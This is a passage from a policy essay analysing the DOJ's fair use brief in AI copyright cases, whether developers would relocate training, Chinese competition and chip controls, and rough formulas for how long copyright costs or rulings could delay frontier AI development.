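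The Department attacked Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory directly, calling it "deeply flawed". Its main example was the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The Department argued that, under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The comparison leaves out the scale and speed that worried Chhabria.

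The Copyright Office had supported a similar dilution theory in its 2025 report. The Department of Justice wrote that the report did not deserve deference and called its reasoning "threadbare". Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, calls the intervention "highly unusual" and notes that it breaks with Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, whom President Trump has tried to remove.

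### Objections to the statement

Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, and that no career antitrust lawyers signed it, though they often sign such filings. This makes the filing weaker evidence of what the government's own copyright specialists think, although its legal reasoning may still be sound. Its claim about competition would also be more convincing if antitrust staff had examined it.

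Vivek Shah, who runs Ziff Davis, called the argument muddled because its proponents complain about the burden of licensing without deciding whether licensing is possible. His company is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest, but the criticism is good. If developers can license what they need at roughly the prices paid so far, the disadvantage is small. All the books in the Bartz settlement would cost about 2% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure. If nobody can license the rest of the web, the disadvantage could be very large. The Department declined to say which outcome it expected.

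A spokesperson for the New York Times accused the administration of siding with trillion-dollar AI companies that simply need to pay fairly. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this statement with Recital 106, which requires those companies to follow European copyright standards in Europe whatever an American court decides. A fair use ruling would therefore not free them from having to respect opt-outs in one of their largest markets.

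Some supporters of fair use also dislike the security argument. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), agrees with the Department's legal analysis and its warning about oligopoly, but calls its claim about foreign rivals "pretty weak" and unnecessary. The argument hasn't always succeeded in court either. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross Intelligence told the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Ross lost the case six months later.

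The government can also protect military projects through a federal law that lets it authorise contractors to use copyrighted works on its behalf. Copyright owners can then claim compensation from the government but can't stop the project. The Department mentioned this law only to deny that it had authorised OpenAI's copying. The law wouldn't cover a developer's whole commercial business, but it weakens the claim that national security requires a broad fair use ruling.

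OpenAI had made the Department's main argument more dramatically in March 2025, when it told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use. In these statements, neither OpenAI nor the Department named a developer that had moved.

### Whether any developer has moved its training

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has moved training to another country because of copyright or privacy law. The largest American developers have faced copyright suits since 2023 and have since chosen the United States for some of their biggest data centres, including OpenAI's in Texas, xAI's in Tennessee and Amazon's for Anthropic in Indiana. They have also planned sites abroad, such as OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi, but the announcements concerned power, investment and customers.

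Japan is a better test because its lenient copyright rule is more than seven years old, and the country is rich, with good universities and plenty of engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in Tokyo, mainly to serve Japanese customers, but no leading developer has made Japan or Singapore the centre of its training. Chips, electricity, money and experienced researchers evidently matter more to developers than a favourable copyright exception.

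American developers have had little reason to leave, which seriously weakens this evidence. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both ruled that the training in their cases was fair use, and no court has ordered a frontier developer to stop. A broad ruling against OpenAI in New York could give developers more reason to leave. OpenAI would probably appeal, negotiate licences and lobby Congress before it moved a major training run, but it might also see renting chips in Japan as a cheap precaution.

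Moving abroad would solve only some of a company's legal problems. Copyright owners could still claim damages for earlier copying in the United States, and they might argue that staff in San Francisco had directed the copying abroad. The company would also need a dataset that it could lawfully copy in the new country. Moving a pirated collection to Singapore, for example, wouldn't satisfy that country's requirement of lawful access.

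Privacy law gives developers even less reason to move their computers. The GDPR can apply to a company based elsewhere if it offers services to people in Europe, so X couldn't have avoided the dispute over Grok by choosing a different data centre. Italy's regulator likewise restricted DeepSeek's chatbot even though the company does its research in China.

Development can also shift between companies in the same country. Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has the posts on X. Users of these services agree to terms that give the company broad rights over what they upload, so a ruling against scraping would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than these three. This might be more likely than a move abroad, since nobody has to relocate. Its effect on risk would depend on which company gained. Meta and xAI have been less willing than OpenAI and Anthropic to sign the EU code,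 but that is weak evidence of how carefully they would handle a dangerous model.

### Late launches are a different problem

People often cite late product launches in Europe as evidence that regulation drives AI development away. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but waited until May 2024 to offer it in the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its models that handle both images and text, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that still denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the model directly.

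These decisions delayed Europeans' access to models but didn't move any training. Meta had built its models and released them elsewhere. The decisions can still harm European businesses, because a company that couldn't build on Llama 4 had to choose another model, possibly a Chinese one with downloadable weights. In that case, customers move to a developer with fewer constraints, even though the research stays where it was.

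Copyright disputes can delay Chinese launches too. In February 2026 Disney threatened legal action over Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, after users made clips of famous film characters. The Information reported in March that ByteDance had put off the model's worldwide launch because of copyright disputes. The dispute delayed foreign sales and meant ByteDance's engineers had to build filters, but the model had already been trained and was available to Chinese users.

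A late launch is evidence that development has moved only if something else also changes, such as the location of a planned training run or the developer's market share. Counting every late European launch would greatly exaggerate how much research has moved.

### Chinese developers, pirated books and American courts

Chinese developers have used shadow libraries. DeepSeek stated in a 2024 paper that it had processed 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive for DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles images and text. In January 2025 Anna's Archive wrote that it had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to its collection. It had a reason to emphasise its Chinese customers, because it was arguing that Western countries should relax copyright for national security. DeepSeek's paper is stronger evidence, though it doesn't cover the training data for the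 company's later models.

American developers also pirated books, as the cases against Anthropic and Meta showed, so any Chinese advantage comes from being able to continue. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, an American company can buy and scan the books instead. If seven million books cost $20 each, including scanning, the total would be $140 million, little more than a day of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure. At that price, piracy is a very small advantage. It would become a large one only if American courts prohibited training on the books altogether or if owners refused to sell licences.

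Copyright owners can sue a Chinese developer in the United States if the developer does business there. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in federal court in California. They allege that its video service, Hailuo, lets American subscribers generate characters such as Darth Vader, and that MiniMax uses those characters in its advertising. MiniMax also develops language models, so it competes with the companies that the Justice Department wants to protect.

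The studios have a better chance of stopping Hailuo's American sales than of stopping MiniMax's training. A US court can rule on videos delivered to customers in California, but US copyright law generally doesn't cover copies that engineers make in Shanghai. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce in mainland China. MiniMax has more to lose than a company with no foreign business, because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and wants customers abroad. It could still leave the US market and continue its research in China.

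Downloadable weights make even a sales ban less effective. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor didn't have to repeat Moonshot's pretraining or copy its dataset. American companies could respond to stricter copyright rules by building on more downloadable foreign models, unless courts decided that the weights themselves contain infringing copies.

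### Chips and the three-month lag

The shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese developers much more than copyright does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the American ban on chip exports was the company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies partly avoided the ban by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

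*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. A company may exaggerate the harm from a rule it wants relaxed. But no Chinese developer is known to have reported anything similar about a copyright claim.

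Chip controls also limit American developers' ability to move abroad. A data centre in Japan or the Gulf depends on chips that the US government can restrict, so a company that left to escape American copyright law would still need American permission for much of its hardware. The present government supports fair use and would have little reason to use chip controls to enforce copyright, but a later one could make compliance with copyright or safety rules a condition of exporting the chips.

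Chinese developers are close behind American ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which don't measure everything a model can do. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in research is probably longer than three months.

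Displacement is more worrying if the Chinese developer Moonshot is only slightly behind American developers, because a delay that affected only the Americans could let Moonshot overtake them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards with further training. These are good reasons to doubt that slowing only American companies would make the world safer.

The lag doesn't show how much a slowdown in America would also slow China. Chinese developers learn from American research, and some train their models on the answers of stronger American ones (distillation). If they rely heavily on those models, a delay at OpenAI or Anthropic would eventually delay them too. But if they could keep up the same pace alone, a three-month American delay would erase the American lead in published models.

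## Calculations of how much time the claims could buy

American developers' best public models are about three months ahead of Moonshot's. A legal claim that delayed one of these developers by a week would hardly change the race, but a four-month delay would erase that developer's lead. Two short formulas convert the claims' costs into rough delays. Both give short delays because a developer's resources grow fast enough to soon make up for most losses.

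### Losing part of the budget

Suppose a claim permanently takes a share *f* of what a developer spends on compute, and its compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The developer is left with 1 − *f* of what it would have had, and it gets back to the original amount once growth has multiplied the remainder by 1/(1 − *f*). Growth compounds, so the time this takes is a ratio of logarithms:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

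If *f* is 5% and *g* is 3, the delay is about 17 days. The developer then stays that far behind its original path.

Estimates of *g* vary. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both assume that compute grows by about 180% a year, which makes *g* 2.8. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold. According to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the compute used for training may grow fivefold a year for another one or two years. These figures measure slightly different things, but they give a reasonable range.

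| Cost | Share of Anthropic's compute spending | Delay if *g* = 2.8 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee status for Mercor's contractors | 0.4% | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| A licence for all the Bartz books | 2% | 7 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Two Bartz instalments every quarter | 8% | 30 days | 22 days | 19 days |
| 10 trillion newly written words every year | about 50% | 246 days | 183 days | 157 days |

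The last two rows are deliberately extreme, since Anthropic pays the Bartz instalments only once and could reuse any text it bought. The other rows are probably too high as well, because most fees are fixed in dollars. If spending grows fourfold, a licence that takes 2% of the budget this year takes 0.5% next year, and the delay shrinks to little more than a day.

The same costs would cause longer delays if the industry grew more slowly. Epoch AI expects growth to slow eventually, because larger orders of compute take longer to deliver. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the 2% licence would cause an 18-day delay.

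### Losing data

Now suppose that a developer without the disputed data needs *k* times as much effective compute to get an equally good model. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, the developer has to wait until growth has supplied the extra factor of *k*:

delay in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*G*)

With *k* at 1.3 and *G* at 6, the delay is about 53 days.

*G* is the growth in compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in algorithms, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 3.5 times. *G* is therefore 9.8 if compute grows 2.8 times, and 17.5 if it grows 5 times.

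Nobody has measured *k* for a frontier model, but the experiments on small models allow a guess. Removing the websites that had opted out didn't lower a small model's average score, so *k* may be 1 for opt-outs, which means no delay. A more pessimistic assumption is that the developer loses 8% of its training text, doesn't replace it, and gets the result of an 8% smaller training run, which makes *k* about 1.09.

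*k* would be higher for a rule that allowed only openly licensed text. In the matched experiment, the model trained on such text scored 2.9 points below the one trained on filtered web pages. Doubling the training of Comma, the larger openly licensed model, raised its average score by 2.7 points. If those points are comparable, closing the gap would take slightly more than one doubling of compute, so *k* would be about 2.1.

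| Loss of data | *k* | Delay if *G* = 9.8 | *G* = 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs, with no loss of performance | 1 | none | none |
| Opt-outs, pessimistic assumption | 1.09 | 14 days | 11 days |
| The illustrative value above | 1.3 | 42 days | 33 days |
| Openly licensed text only | 2.1 | 119 days | 95 days |
| A tenfold penalty | 10 | 368 days | 294 days |

The estimate of 2.1 is very rough, because the two scores come from different tests and models of different sizes. With *G* at 9.8, the delay would be 65 days if *k* were 1.5 and 222 days if it were 4. The delay would also differ between skills. Comma did well at programming for its size, so the delay for programming might be close to zero.

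These values of *G* may also be out of date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A developer that advances twice as fast recovers twice as fast, which would cut the 119 days to about 60. Across the plausible range of speedups, the delay would be 40 to 91 days.

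Some of a developer's progress also doesn't depend on pretraining text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A copyright ruling that removed a lot of text would also keep perplexity higher, though by accident. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges one weakness of such a limit, which is that it misses advances made outside pretraining. The formula for lost data has the same weakness, so it probably overstates the delay for skills that models learn mostly through reinforcement learning.

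### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that the developer keeps training and growing. Under an injunction against training, the delay would instead depend on how long the order lasted and how much the developer caught up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. A three-month pause delays progress by three months if progress then resumes at its old rate, but causes no lasting delay if the developer returns to the path it would have followed anyway. AI Impacts expects a result between these two.

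A forced deletion would delay a developer by at least the months needed for retraining. If no amount of compute can replace the missing text, the limit on data is a hard one and *k* has no finite value. A developer restricted to openly licensed text could reach that limit if further training passes over the text stopped helping.

A collapse in investment could cause the longest delay because it would reduce the growth rate of compute. Compute that grows by a factor of 2.8 each year increases tenfold in about 2.2 years. If frightened investors halved the logarithmic growth rate, compute would grow by a factor of 1.67 each year, and the same increase would take 4.5 years.

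Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the task length that AI can handle. They applied it to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability is seven years.

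Those delays come from slower spending in general, and no lawsuit has yet slowed spending that much. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out AI researchers making software progress much faster without more chips. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025, now that AI does a good deal of Anthropic's research, so the true delays might be shorter.

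### Why a six-week delay might buy three days

Anthropic's voluntary delay of a training run is a useful comparison. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

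The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. During the six weeks, its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have, and the chips reserved for pretraining can run other experiments. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November, so the new model arrives late but should be better than one started in November. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

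A restriction that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. If the company did this throughout the period when AI increasingly automates its own development, Lifland's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each model and slows work on the next one. It is still modest because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait.

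Limiting research compute would cause a much longer delay. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability driven by AI research on AI) by about a year. The budget formula gives a similar delay of 1.4 years when *g* is 2.8, since cutting the share from 66% to 15% removes 77% of research compute. This is some evidence that the formula is roughly right for losses of compute, even if it slightly overestimates the delay when progress is speeding up.

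A court order that blocked one pretraining run for a few weeks would resemble Anthropic's delay, because other research could continue. To have an effect like the cap, a claim would have to keep depriving a developer of most of its research compute. None of the costs in the first table comes close to doing that, except the cost of newly written text, which no current lawsuit seeks.

People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. By either standard, a delay of days or weeks is of little use unless it leads to a longer one.

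### The length of lawsuits

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

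At the recent pace, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in ten months, which is how long the authors in Bartz waited for Judge Alsup's ruling. During a 19-month appeal like the one in Ross, they would grow 39-fold, from 27 hours to about half a year of full-time work. The 119-day delay from training only on openly licensed text is about as long as time horizons take to double.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,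 though both are tenfold increases. A 39-fold rise from today's level might therefore take more or less progress than an earlier 39-fold rise did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. He finds that the time horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If he is right, courts have more time than they would if the METR trend held. But his objection is weaker for some of the most dangerous skills, such as hacking, which resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does because a program can check whether an attack succeeded.

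Whether a judgment would arrive before AI can outperform top experts depends heavily on which forecast is right. If an appeal in the New York Times case took as long as the one in Ross, it would end in August 2028. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for the milestone is July 2027, about a year before that. In ronbodkin's own model, AI improves more slowly at judging which research results matter in practice and reaches the milestone in February 2029, about six months after the appeal would end.

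### The odds of a ruling against training

In 2023, bettors on a prediction market put the chance of it being illegal in the United States to train AI on art crawled from the web at 24%. The question is still open, because no American appeals court has ruled on training a generative model. Morrison Foerster's February 2026 forecast that final answers were unlikely that year therefore looks sound.

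Since 2023, developers have won on training in Bartz and Kadrey but lost in Ross. 24% now seems somewhat high as the odds of a ruling against training in general, but too low as the odds of a ruling against some developer over some kind of product. A bet on whether training is "illegal" also fits poorly with a split ruling like the one in Bartz.

Still, someone who wants to delay AI development can use the figure to estimate how much a copyright lawsuit might help. If there were a 24% chance that courts would limit every developer to openly licensed text, and this delayed each of them by 119 days, the expected delay would be about 29 days. At METR's faster pace of progress, it would be about 14 days. Licensing would reduce the delay further, since copyright owners who won such a ruling would have good reason to sell licences.
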